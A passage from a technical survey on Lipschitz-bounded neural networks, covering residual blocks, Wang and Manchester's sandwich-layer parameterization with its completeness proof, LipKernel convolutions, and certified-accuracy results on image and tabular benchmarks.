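but the published formula leaves out the two mixed terms of the product. Take $\gamma=1$, $A=0.5$ and $B=C=0.8$, with a single ReLU neuron and $\Lambda=1$. The published formula gives $D_2\approx0.29$, so the block appears to be safe. Its slope for positive inputs is $0.5+0.8\cdot0.8=1.14$, above the bound of 1. The correct value of $D_2$ is $-0.56$. The same terms are missing for deeper blocks. Without a skip connection $A$ is zero and the mixed terms vanish, so the paper's feedforward version does not have this error.

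Juston and colleagues tested both versions on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, which are tables of measurements from fields such as physics and biology. All the networks had four hidden layers. At radius 72/255, the residual version had an average certified accuracy of 52.9%, against 49.8% for SLL, and it beat SLL on 83 of the 121 datasets. Sandwich layers did best, with 55.9%. The residual version and SLL did not differ statistically significantly in clean accuracy.

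If the code follows the published formula, the certified accuracies of the residual version are not guaranteed. The radii are also hard to interpret, because 72/255 is a convention for pixel values and has no natural meaning for tabular measurements. Juston and colleagues did not train on CIFAR-10 or larger image datasets because the convolutional version required too much computation.

### Which functions residual ReLU networks can represent

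Every square matrix with norm at most 1 is a product of symmetric matrices with norm at most 1. The polar decomposition writes it as an orthogonal matrix times a positive semidefinite one with the same singular values, so the semidefinite factor also has norm at most 1. The orthogonal factor is a product of reflections, which are symmetric matrices of norm 1. Meunier and colleagues incorrectly state in an appendix that some linear maps with Lipschitz bound 1 have no such factorization, and conclude that stacks of linear convex-potential steps cannot represent them.

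The theorem in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that ReLU residual networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set applies to networks built from CPL-type steps, with any step size up to the safe limit. The main step of the proof is to show that one ReLU neuron can sort two numbers. With $w=(-1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$, the layer $x-2w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$ maps

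$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}\ \mapsto\ \begin{pmatrix}u+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)\\v-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\max(u,v)\\\min(u,v)\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is MaxMin. Running any two networks in the family side by side and sorting their outputs gives the maximum and minimum of the two functions. For any two points, and any values a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, the family also contains a function that takes those values. These two properties are enough for approximation, by a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that Anil and colleagues proved for their GroupSort result.

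The proof leaves the norm of the first linear map unconstrained and keeps only the networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. Even feeding the same input to two networks requires a map of norm $\sqrt2$. The layers of such a network therefore do not certify its Lipschitz bound, and the paper suggests controlling the bound with a penalty during training. A second theorem avoids this problem by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers. Every layer then satisfies a simple constraint, and a fixed width is enough if the network can be arbitrarily deep.

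## The sandwich layer: parameterizing every network that LipSDP certifies

LipSDP imposes a single condition on the whole network, so one layer can stretch distances if its neighbours compensate. Wang and Manchester found a formula that turns unconstrained parameters into weights that satisfy this condition, and proved that it can produce all such weights.

### Why the allowed weights are hard to search

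The set of weights that satisfy a given LipSDP bound is not convex. For example, a network with one hidden neuron, $w_1\sigma(w_0x)$, has the LipSDP bound $|w_0w_1|$. The weights $(w_0,w_1)=(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both have a bound of 1, but their average, $(5.05,\,5.05)$, has a bound of about 25.5.

A change of variables makes the set convex. The matrix inequality contains the hidden weights only through the products $\hat W_k=\Lambda_kW_k$, so it is linear if $\hat W_k$ and $\Lambda_k$ are the unknowns. For the single neuron with $\gamma=1$, it reduces to

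$$2\lambda\ \ge\ \hat w^2+w_1^2,$$

which describes a convex bowl, and the original weight is $w_0=\hat w/\lambda$. A gradient step can still leave the bowl, so training still needs projections or barrier terms. Revay and colleagues note that an earlier method that built the semidefinite program into training took almost 50 times as long as ordinary training.

### From matrix factors to equilibrium networks

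An alternative is to make the matrix positive semidefinite by construction. In *A nonlinear programming algorithm for solving semidefinite programs via low-rank factorization* (2003), Burer and Monteiro replaced the unknown matrix $X$ of a semidefinite program with $RR^\top$, where $R$ is rectangular with as few columns as possible. This makes the problem nonconvex, but that matters less for neural networks, whose training loss is not convex anyway.

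Revay and colleagues applied a related idea to equilibrium networks, which define their hidden values $z$ by an equation instead of computing them layer by layer:

$$z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b_z),\qquad y=W_oz+b_y.$$

An ordinary feedforward network is the special case in which $z$ stacks all the hidden layers and $W$ has nonzero blocks only just below its diagonal. For equilibrium networks, the strict version of the LipSDP condition is

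$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda-\tfrac1\gamma\big(W_o^\top W_o+\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda\big)\succ0,$$

where $\succ0$ means that all eigenvalues are positive. This condition also guarantees that the equation for $z$ has exactly one solution. To satisfy it, choose $U$, $W_o$, a positive diagonal $\Lambda$, any square matrix $V$ and any skew-symmetric matrix $S$, and set

$$\Lambda W=\Lambda-\tfrac1{2\gamma}\big(W_o^\top W_o+\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda\big)-V^\top V-\epsilon I-S$$

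with a small $\epsilon>0$. Substituting this into the condition cancels everything except $2V^\top V+2\epsilon I$, which has only positive eigenvalues.

On MNIST, an equilibrium network trained this way with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a test error of 2.36%, and an attack found a sensitivity of 0.865. An unconstrained equilibrium network had a slightly lower error, 2.08%, but a sensitivity of at least 239. Training took about the same time per epoch with and without the bound.

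The formula generally makes every entry of $W$ nonzero, so it does not produce the pattern of zeros that makes a network feedforward. Evaluating an equilibrium network also requires solving its equation for every input, usually by iteration. Wang and Manchester write that the methods based on this idea did not scale to large deep networks. Their own construction preserves the zeros.

### A factor with two diagonals

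Let $H$ be the block-tridiagonal LipSDP matrix for a feedforward network with weights $W_0,\dots,W_L$. A factor with nonzero blocks only on its diagonal and directly below it gives the same pattern of zeros:

$$H=2PP^\top,\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}D_{-1}&&&\\-V_0&D_0&&\\&\ddots&\ddots&\\&&-V_L&D_L\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two block rows of $P$ have a column in common only if they are neighbours, so all other blocks of $PP^\top$ are zero. The remaining blocks must match those of $H$. For a hidden layer, this means

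$$V_kV_k^\top+D_kD_k^\top=\Lambda_k,\qquad 2V_kD_{k-1}^\top=\Lambda_kW_k.$$

The second equation merely defines $W_k$. The first is a real constraint because $\Lambda_k$ must be diagonal, and a sum of two arbitrary products is not. Wang and Manchester therefore write $\Lambda_k=\Psi_k^2$ with $\Psi_k=\mathrm{diag}(e^{d_k})$ for a free vector $d_k$, and set $D_k=\Psi_kA_k$ and $V_k=\Psi_kB_k$. The constraint becomes

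$$A_kA_k^\top+B_kB_k^\top=I,$$

so the rows of the combined matrix $(A_k\;\,B_k)$ must be orthonormal. The rectangular Cayley transform produces such a matrix from two free matrices $X_k$ and $Y_k$. The biases stay free. The weights of the layers between the first and the last are then

$$W_k=2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}.$$

The corner blocks of $H$ are $\gamma I$, which gives the first and last weight matrices slightly different formulas:

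$$W_0=\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\Psi_0^{-1}B_0,\qquad W_L=\sqrt{2\gamma}\,B_LA_{L-1}^\top\Psi_{L-1}.$$

In the main text of their paper, Wang and Manchester write $H=PP^\top$ and $\Lambda_k=\frac12\Psi_k^2$. With their boundary values, this would make the upper-left block $\frac\gamma2I$ instead of $\gamma I$. Their appendix uses $\Lambda_k=\Psi_k^2$, which fits every block. Both choices give the same weights.

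For the network with one hidden neuron, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are numbers with $A_0^2+B_0^2=1$, so they are the cosine and sine of some angle $\varphi$. The product of the two weights is

$$w_0w_1=2\gamma A_0B_0B_1=\gamma\sin(2\varphi)\,B_1,\qquad|B_1|\le1.$$

The product of the two weights always lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ and can equal either bound. The number $\psi_0$ cancels from the product and only determines how it is split between the two weights.

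Between two layers of $n$ neurons, the construction's free matrices have $2n^2$ entries, twice as many as an ordinary network's weight matrix. Each training step also inverts an $n$-by-$n$ matrix for every such layer. After training, a fully connected network needs to store only the matrices $W_k$, and it runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same size.

### The completeness theorem

By the theorem, a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition with positive multipliers if and only if its weights have the form above. One direction is immediate, because $v^\top Hv=2\|P^\top v\|^2\ge0$ for every vector $v$.

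For the converse, start with weights and multipliers that satisfy the condition, and set $\Psi_k=\Lambda_k^{1/2}$. Eliminating the blocks of $H$ one at a time gives the Schur complements

$$S_{-1}=\gamma I,\qquad S_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kS_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,$$

which are all positive semidefinite because $H$ is. Suppose that the previous step has produced a matrix $A_{k-1}$ with $S_{k-1}=2\Psi_{k-1}A_{k-1}A_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$. Solving the weight formula for $B_k$ gives

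$$B_k=\tfrac12\Psi_kW_k\Psi_{k-1}^{-1}(A_{k-1}^\top)^{-1},$$

and substituting this into the Schur complement gives

$$S_k=2\Psi_k(I-B_kB_k^\top)\Psi_k.$$

Since $S_k$ is positive semidefinite, so is $I-B_kB_k^\top$. It therefore has a square root $A_k$ that satisfies $A_kA_k^\top+B_kB_k^\top=I$, and the recursion continues to the next layer. The last layer works the same way with different constants.

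If $A_{k-1}$ is not invertible, its pseudoinverse replaces the inverse, which means inverting the matrix where possible and giving zero elsewhere. This loses no information, because $H\succeq0$ makes the rows of $W_k\Psi_{k-1}^{-1}$ orthogonal to every vector that $A_{k-1}^\top$ maps to zero. If $A_{k-1}=0$, then $W_k=0$. Wang and Manchester's proof then resets $A_{k-1}$ to the identity, which violates $A_{k-1}A_{k-1}^\top+B_{k-1}B_{k-1}^\top=I$. The theorem still holds, because keeping $A_{k-1}=0$ and choosing $B_k=0$ and $A_k=I$ gives the required weights.

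The Cayley transform cannot produce an eigenvalue of $-1$, but this excludes no networks here because many choices of $A_k$ give the same weights. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, replacing $A_k$ with $A_kQ$ and $B_{k+1}$ with $B_{k+1}Q$ leaves $B_{k+1}A_k^\top$ unchanged. We can therefore always choose $A_k$ to be the positive semidefinite square root of $I-B_kB_k^\top$, which has no negative eigenvalues.

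Requiring positive multipliers excludes some weights. For example, we can add a third neuron with input weight 1 and output weight 0 to the two-neuron network for $|x|$. For $\gamma=1$, the only solution of the matrix inequality is then $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ and $\lambda_3=0$, so the parameterization cannot produce these weights. But a neuron whose multiplier must be zero does not affect the output. Setting all its weights to zero gives the same function and allows a positive multiplier, so the parameterization loses no functions.

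### Which networks the theorem covers

Every ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 is in the set for $\gamma=1$. To see this, set every multiplier to $I$. The matrix $H$ is then a sum of overlapping blocks

$$\begin{pmatrix}I&-W_k^\top\\-W_k&I\end{pmatrix},$$

each of which is positive semidefinite exactly when $\|W_k\|\le1$. The parameterization therefore includes the fully connected ReLU networks that spectral normalization, AOL or orthogonal layers can produce, and also others whose weight matrices have larger norms.

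The sandwich parameterization does not include networks with MaxMin, and skip connections do not fit it directly either. When Juston and colleagues factored the matrix for a residual block, the skip connection's corner blocks filled the entire last row of the triangular factor, so its nonzero blocks no longer fit on two diagonals.

The theorem covers every network that LipSDP certifies, but LipSDP does not certify every network whose true Lipschitz constant is at most $\gamma$. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the limits of slope restrictions with the function $\sigma(\mu x)-\sigma(\lambda x)$, where $\mu>\lambda>0$. If we know only that the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1, the best possible bound is $\mu$. With ReLU, $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=\frac12$, the function is $\frac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is $\frac12$. The parameterization with $\gamma=\frac12$ cannot produce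 these two-neuron weights, although it can produce the same function with one neuron.

In other cases, no choice of weights gives the function a tight LipSDP bound. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes $f(x)=x$ for every real $x$. When $x$ is large and positive, only neurons with positive input weights contribute to the slope, so their contributions must add up to 1. When $x$ is large and negative, the same holds for neurons with negative input weights. LipSDP allows for all of these neurons being active at once, for a total slope of 2, so its bound is at least 2. On a bounded range, such as pixel values, a bound of 1 is possible because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+c)-c$ equals $x$ for all $x\ge-c$ and has a LipSDP bound of 1.

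### Splitting the network into layers

The formula for $W_k$ contains $A_{k-1}$ and $\Psi_{k-1}$, so neighbouring weight matrices share parameters. Wang and Manchester separate them by grouping the factors differently. With $h_0=\sqrt\gamma\,x$, the same network is

$$h_{k+1}=\sqrt2\,A_k^\top\Psi_k\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kh_k+b_k\big),\qquad y=\sqrt\gamma\,B_Lh_L+b_L.$$

Each step from $h_k$ to $h_{k+1}$ is a sandwich layer, with the activation between two jointly constrained matrices. The layers no longer share parameters, so software can treat them as independent modules.

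Each sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz. To prove this, drop the index $k$ and write $\Delta h$ for a change in the layer's input and $\Delta z$ for the resulting change after the activation. The slope restriction, with $\Psi^2$ as the multiplier, gives

$$\|\Psi\Delta z\|^2\ \le\ \Delta z^\top\Psi^2\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\Delta h\big)=\sqrt2\,(B^\top\Psi\Delta z)^\top\Delta h.$$

Set $p=\sqrt2\,B^\top\Psi\Delta z$. Since $AA^\top=I-BB^\top$, the squared change in the output is

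$$2\|A^\top\Psi\Delta z\|^2=2\|\Psi\Delta z\|^2-\|p\|^2\ \le\ 2p^\top\Delta h-\|p\|^2=\|\Delta h\|^2-\|\Delta h-p\|^2\ \le\ \|\Delta h\|^2.$$

The matrix $B$ determines how strongly the input drives each neuron, and $A$ determines how much of the neurons' output the layer passes on. The constraint makes one smaller as the other grows. For example, a direction with $BB^\top=1$ has $AA^\top=0$, so the layer passes on nothing from it.

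The matrices $\Psi^{-1}$ and $\Psi$ turn the activation into $\Psi\sigma(\Psi^{-1}v+b)$, whose slopes still lie between 0 and 1. Wang and Manchester write that this lets the optimizer search over a rich set of activations. That is true for tanh, since $\psi\tanh(v/\psi)$ levels off at $\pm\psi$ and is nearly linear over a wider range when $\psi$ is large. With ReLU, which they used by default in their experiments, the shape does not change:

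$$\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\Psi^{-1}v+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v+\Psi b).$$

Here $\Psi$ only rescales the biases. It may affect how training proceeds, but it adds no new functions.

If the activation is the identity, the sandwich layer is linear with weight matrix $2A^\top B$. Wang and Manchester proved that this form includes every matrix $W$ of spectral norm at most 1. Take a singular value $s$ of $W$, and give $A$ and $B$ the singular values

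$$a=\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+s}+\sqrt{1-s}\big),\qquad b=\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+s}-\sqrt{1-s}\big)$$

in matching directions. Then $a^2+b^2=1$ and $2ab=s$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ comes from $A=I/\sqrt2$ and $B=Q/\sqrt2$, even if it is a reflection.

### The absolute value with a bound of exactly 1

For $\gamma=1$, the parameterization produces the two-neuron ReLU network for $|x|$ with

$$\Psi_0=I,\qquad B_0=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_0=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_1=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

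The constraint holds because $B_0B_0^\top$ projects onto the direction $(1,-1)$ and $A_0A_0^\top$ onto the perpendicular direction $(1,1)$, so they add up to $I$. The weight formulas give

$$W_0=\sqrt2\,B_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\sqrt2\,B_1A_0^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The guaranteed bound is exactly 1, even though both matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$ and the product bound is 2.

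In sandwich-layer form, the network first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Multiplying these by $\sqrt2A_0^\top$ gives the vector $(|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, which has length $|x|$, and $B_1$ takes a scaled sum of its two entries to obtain $|x|$.

The same matrices also rule out the output weights $(1,-1)$, which would make the network compute $x$. With this $B_0$, the matrix $A_0$ removes the direction $(1,-1)$, so $W_1$ can only be a multiple of $(1,1)$. Getting the identity network's weights requires $\gamma=2$, which is the bound LipSDP gives for that network.

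### Convolutions in the Fourier domain

For images, $A$ and $B$ become circular convolutions, and $\Psi$ has one positive scale per channel. Like Trockman and Kolter's layer, the sandwich layer applies the Cayley transform separately at each frequency. Because the kernel is real, the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, so only about half of them need to be inverted. For a 32-by-32 image, a layer with $q$ hidden channels inverts 544 $q$-by-$q$ matrices instead of 1,024.

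The activation acts on individual pixels, so it cannot be applied in the Fourier domain. The layer therefore Fourier-transforms its input, multiplies by $B$, and transforms back to add the biases and apply the activation. It then transforms the result, multiplies by $A^\top$, and transforms back. This takes four Fourier transforms of the image data per layer, compared with two for a purely linear orthogonal convolution.

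As with Trockman and Kolter's layer, the resulting kernels are generally as large as the image. With 64 input and 64 output channels and a 32-by-32 image, storing $A$ and $B$ at the required frequencies takes about 4.5 million complex numbers. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution with the same channels has 36,864 weights.

### LipKernel: bounded convolutions without the Fourier transform

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, avoid these costs by constructing the entries of a small kernel directly. They begin by splitting the LipSDP condition into one condition per layer. For a fully connected layer with input change $\Delta u$ and output change $\Delta z$, the condition is

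$$\begin{pmatrix}X_-&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-X\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad\Delta z^\top X\Delta z\ \le\ \Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u.$$

The matrices $X_-$ and $X$ are used to measure changes before and after the layer, and each layer's $X$ is the next layer's $X_-$. Choosing $X_-=\gamma^2I$ for the first layer and $X=I$ for the output gives the Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ for the whole network. Ordinary 1-Lipschitz layers also fit this scheme, but they use $I$ at every step, which weights changes in all directions equally.

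In the network for $|x|$, the matrix $X$ after the hidden layer has all four entries equal to 1, so $\Delta z^\top X\Delta z=(\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2$. This depends only on the sum of the two changes, which is all the output layer uses. Pauli and colleagues illustrate the same effect for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Enclosing the possible hidden changes in an ellipse proves a Lipschitz bound of 1, while enclosing them in a circle proves a bound of almost 2.

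Their example of the gain in expressiveness is the tanh network that approximates a cosine. LipSDP's invalid coupled multipliers gave this same network a bound near zero, while valid diagonal multipliers give it a bound of 1. Both its weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so dividing them by their norms would limit the slope to $\frac12$, but the cosine's steepest slope is 1.

For fully connected layers, the LipKernel formula is identical to Wang and Manchester's. The new part concerns convolutions. Consider first a one-dimensional signal, which a convolution can process one position at a time while keeping the previous $r$ inputs in a memory $m$:

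$$m_{i+1}=\mathbf Am_i+\mathbf Bu_i,\qquad v_i=\mathbf Cm_i+\mathbf Du_i+b,\qquad z_i=\sigma(v_i).$$

The fixed matrices $\mathbf A$ and $\mathbf B$ move inputs through the memory, and $\mathbf C$ and $\mathbf D$ contain the kernel. The condition for this layer uses an additional positive definite matrix $Q$ to measure changes in the memory. It guarantees that

$$\Delta m_{i+1}^\top Q\,\Delta m_{i+1}+\Delta z_i^\top X\Delta z_i\ \le\ \Delta m_i^\top Q\,\Delta m_i+\Delta u_i^\top X_-\Delta u_i.$$

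The memory starts empty, so its initial change is zero. Summing the inequalities over all positions cancels the intermediate memory terms and leaves the required bound on the whole signal.

The construction first chooses $Q$ and then the kernel. With $T=Q^{-1}$, it is enough to solve

$$T-\mathbf AT\mathbf A^\top=R,\qquad R=\mathbf BX_-^{-1}\mathbf B^\top+G^\top G+\epsilon I,$$

where $G$ is a free matrix. Every input leaves the memory after $r$ steps, so $\mathbf A^r=0$ and the solution is the finite sum $T=\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\mathbf A^kR(\mathbf A^\top)^k$. The Cayley transform then produces $\mathbf C$ and $\mathbf D$ in much the same way as it produces the weights of a fully connected layer. Pauli, Wang, Manchester and Allgöwer had published this one-dimensional version a year earlier in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023).

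A convolution over an image needs two memories, one for each direction. The corresponding two-dimensional equation has no general solution, but Pauli and colleagues constructed one for kernels of finite size. One memory evolves independently of the other, so they solve for its matrix first and use the result to find the second. To keep a remaining matrix positive definite, they use the inequality behind SLL, which can be stricter than necessary. They prove that every kernel they construct satisfies the condition, but they don't prove that their method can produce all such kernels. The completeness theorem for fully connected layers therefore does not extend to LipKernel's image convolutions.

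LipKernel supports zero padding, strides (steps of more than one pixel) and pooling layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. For max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, LipKernel requires $X$ to be diagonal. Sandwich convolutions require circular padding, and Wang and Manchester's code accepts only images whose side length is a power of two.

The largest practical difference is in speed after training. Pauli and colleagues timed single layers with random weights on a laptop processor, across a range of channel counts and image sizes. LipKernel took between less than 1 millisecond and about 100 milliseconds. Sandwich layers and Trockman and Kolter's orthogonal layers took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds, two to three orders of magnitude longer. According to Pauli and colleagues, evaluating a sandwich layer in the Fourier domain includes computing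 matrix inverses. These depend only on the weights, so a program could compute them once and store them, which would narrow the gap, but it would still have to compute the Fourier transforms.

They also trained small ReLU networks on MNIST for 20 epochs. The table shows averages over three runs for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Lipschitz bound | Layer | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
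|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orthogonal | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| 1 | Sandwich | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| 2 | Orthogonal | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| 2 | Sandwich | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| 4 | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
| 4 | Sandwich | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |

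Sandwich layers were the most accurate in every comparison, and LipKernel came second. All the networks used ReLU, so the table does not show how large the gap would be if the orthogonal layers had their usual MaxMin activations.

Pauli and colleagues also compared LipKernel with AOL in a second architecture, which uses average pooling. LipKernel had higher clean accuracy at all three bounds (94.9% against 93.0% at $\gamma=2$, for example). They also report significantly better robustness than AOL at bounds 1 and 2, but their certified accuracies do not fully support this. At $\gamma=2$, AOL was ahead at the larger radii (80.4% against 77.8% at 108/255), and at $\gamma=1$ the two were almost equal at that radius. LipKernel's advantage at these bounds was clearer under attack. At $\gamma=1$, the largest sensitivity they found was 0.76 for LipKernel and 0.93 for AOL, so LipKernel's guarantee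 may be looser than AOL's in this architecture.

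## What the sandwich-layer experiments found

Sandwich layers can produce every network that LipSDP certifies, but that flexibility is only useful if training uses it. In 2023, Wang and Manchester tested whether it does, using a curve-fitting problem and image classification.

### Fitting a square wave

The curve-fitting target has one input and jumps between the values 0 and 1 at $x=-1$, $x=0$ and $x=1$. A network with Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ cannot jump, so its best fit has a ramp of slope $\gamma$ at each of these points. Wang and Manchester searched each trained network for its largest sensitivity and divided the result by the guaranteed bound to get the tightness. The search can miss the steepest point, so the true tightness may be higher than reported.

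All the networks had 8 hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. Each sandwich layer needs two matrices, so the sandwich network had 86 neurons per layer while the others had 128. Training used 300 points and lasted 200 epochs.

| Tightness at | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| $\gamma=5$ | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
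| $\gamma=10$ | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 1, a ramp from 0 to 1 is one unit wide, so the three ramps touch. With a bound of 10, the ramps are 0.1 wide and separated by flat stretches. The network then has to be as steep as its bound allows in a few places and flat elsewhere, and only the sandwich network came close to this.

The activation function probably explains part of the gap between the sandwich layer and the AOL and orthogonal layers. Wang and Manchester used ReLU by default, while AOL and orthogonal layers are usually used with MaxMin. Anil and colleagues showed that ReLU networks with norm-bounded weights cannot even compute $|x|$. The test does not separate the effect of the layer from that of the activation.

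### How norms can multiply to 65.9 in a 1-Lipschitz network

With a Lipschitz bound of 1, each layer in the AOL and orthogonal networks had a tightness of at least 99% on its own, but the complete networks reached only 77.2% and 74.1%, respectively. The bound loosens when layers are combined because the changes that one layer passes on at full strength are not the ones that the next layer preserves best.

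In the sandwich network with bound 1, the spectral norms of the nine weight matrices multiplied to 65.9. The network for $|x|$ shows how such a network can still be 1-Lipschitz. Chain eight copies of it, so that each copy takes the previous output as its input. The output weights $(1,1)$ of one copy and the input weights $(1,-1)^\top$ of the next merge into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

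which has spectral norm 2. The chain has eight hidden layers, and its nine weight matrices have norms $\sqrt2$, then 2 seven times, then $\sqrt2$. The product bound is 256, but the chain still computes $|x|$, and LipSDP gives it the exact bound of 1. Each matrix could double a change in which both neurons move together, but only one of the two neurons is ever active.

The sandwich parameterization allows weight matrices $W_k$ with norms above 1 because it does not constrain them directly. In the formula $W_k=2\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$, the matrices $A_{k-1}$ and $B_k$ have norms of at most 1, so $W_k$ can have norm 2 even if both $\Psi$ matrices are the identity. The Lipschitz guarantee applies to each complete sandwich layer, including its activation.

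The 65.9 figure may exaggerate the advantage over the product bound, because the $\Psi$ matrices can raise this figure just by rescaling neurons. A fairer comparison would use the smallest product bound that rescaling can give.

### Accuracy under attack

Wang and Manchester tested image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. They compared AOL, orthogonal and sandwich layers in nearly the same architecture, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. SLL is a residual layer, so for SLL they used the much larger networks from the SLL paper.

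The table shows the most accurate size of each competing layer and all sizes of the sandwich network, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Seconds per epoch | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AOL large | 48M | 73 | 31.6% | 26.5% | 22.2% | 18.7% |
| | Orthogonal large | 48M | 55 | 52.2% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 27.4% |
| | SLL large | 118M | 121 | 54.8% | 44.0% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
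| | Sandwich small | 3M | 19 | 54.2% | 44.3% | 35.5% | 28.4% |
| | Sandwich medium | 12M | 23 | 56.5% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 31.5% |
| | Sandwich large | 48M | 78 | 57.5% | 48.5% | 40.2% | 32.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AOL small | 11M | 62 | 17.4% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| | Orthogonal medium | 43M | 89 | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| | SLL medium | 314M | 363 | 30.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% | 15.7% |
| | Sandwich small | 10M | 60 | 34.7% | 29.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
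| | Sandwich medium | 37M | 139 | 35.0% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 21.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the sandwich network with 12 million parameters beat an SLL network about ten times its size and took a fifth as long to train per epoch. The paper gives only plots for CIFAR-10, where an SLL network with 41 million parameters was slightly ahead of a sandwich network with 3 million. Sandwich layers beat AOL and orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10 at every Lipschitz bound.

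The comparison with orthogonal layers is the most informative because the architectures, parameter counts and activations nearly match. Sandwich layers scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher on CIFAR-100 and about 4 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet, but the largest sandwich networks took 40% to 60% longer to train per epoch. As in the square-wave test, orthogonal layers might have done better with the MaxMin activation.

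The AOL results clearly understate how well that layer can perform. Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network has a certified accuracy of 33.7% on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, while the AOL network in this test had an accuracy of only 26.5% under attack. One likely reason is the use of ReLU. Another is the average pooling that Wang and Manchester added after the convolutions because AOL layers cannot skip pixels. They also trained all networks for only 100 epochs, whereas Araujo and colleagues trained SLL for 1,000.

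### What raising γ does

Wang and Manchester trained networks with Lipschitz bounds $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 16 and picked the bound that gave the highest accuracy under attacks of size 36/255. This was 2 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for Tiny-ImageNet, and the table uses these values for every layer type. The same bound may not suit every type, since AOL responded differently to $\gamma$ than the others.

The experiments also compared Lipschitz bounds of 1, 10 and 100 on CIFAR-10 and of 1, 2 and 4 on CIFAR-100. With a suitable bound, every layer type except AOL gave higher clean accuracy than an unconstrained convolutional network. Too small a bound reduced clean accuracy, but the smallest bounds worked best against perturbations of 72/255 and 108/255, again except with AOL. On CIFAR-10 at 72/255, the advantage over the unconstrained network was close to 60 percentage points.

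Raising $\gamma$ does not give the network any new decision boundaries. Dividing the output of a network with bound $\gamma$ by $\gamma$ gives a network with bound 1 that makes the same predictions. What changes is how the loss function treats the margins. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the loss subtracts $3\sqrt2/2$ from the score of the correct class, which encourages margins above this value. In a network with bound $\gamma$, a margin of this size certifies the radius

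$$\frac{3\sqrt2/2}{\sqrt2\,\gamma}=\frac{1.5}{\gamma}.$$

The target radius in training is 1.5 with $\gamma=1$ and 0.375 with $\gamma=4$. A smaller target leaves the network more freedom to fit the training images but gives less protection against large perturbations.

These radii apply to normalized images. In the attack tests, preprocessing subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which increases the distances between images. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the bound with respect to the original pixels is therefore about $4.1\gamma$. The nominal bound of 100 becomes about 410, and certifying an image at a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 82.

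Wang and Manchester also tracked test error during training. The sandwich network's error fell below the unconstrained network's final error in less than half as many epochs. The unconstrained network's error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent, while the errors of the Lipschitz-bounded networks fell steadily.

### Last-layer normalization

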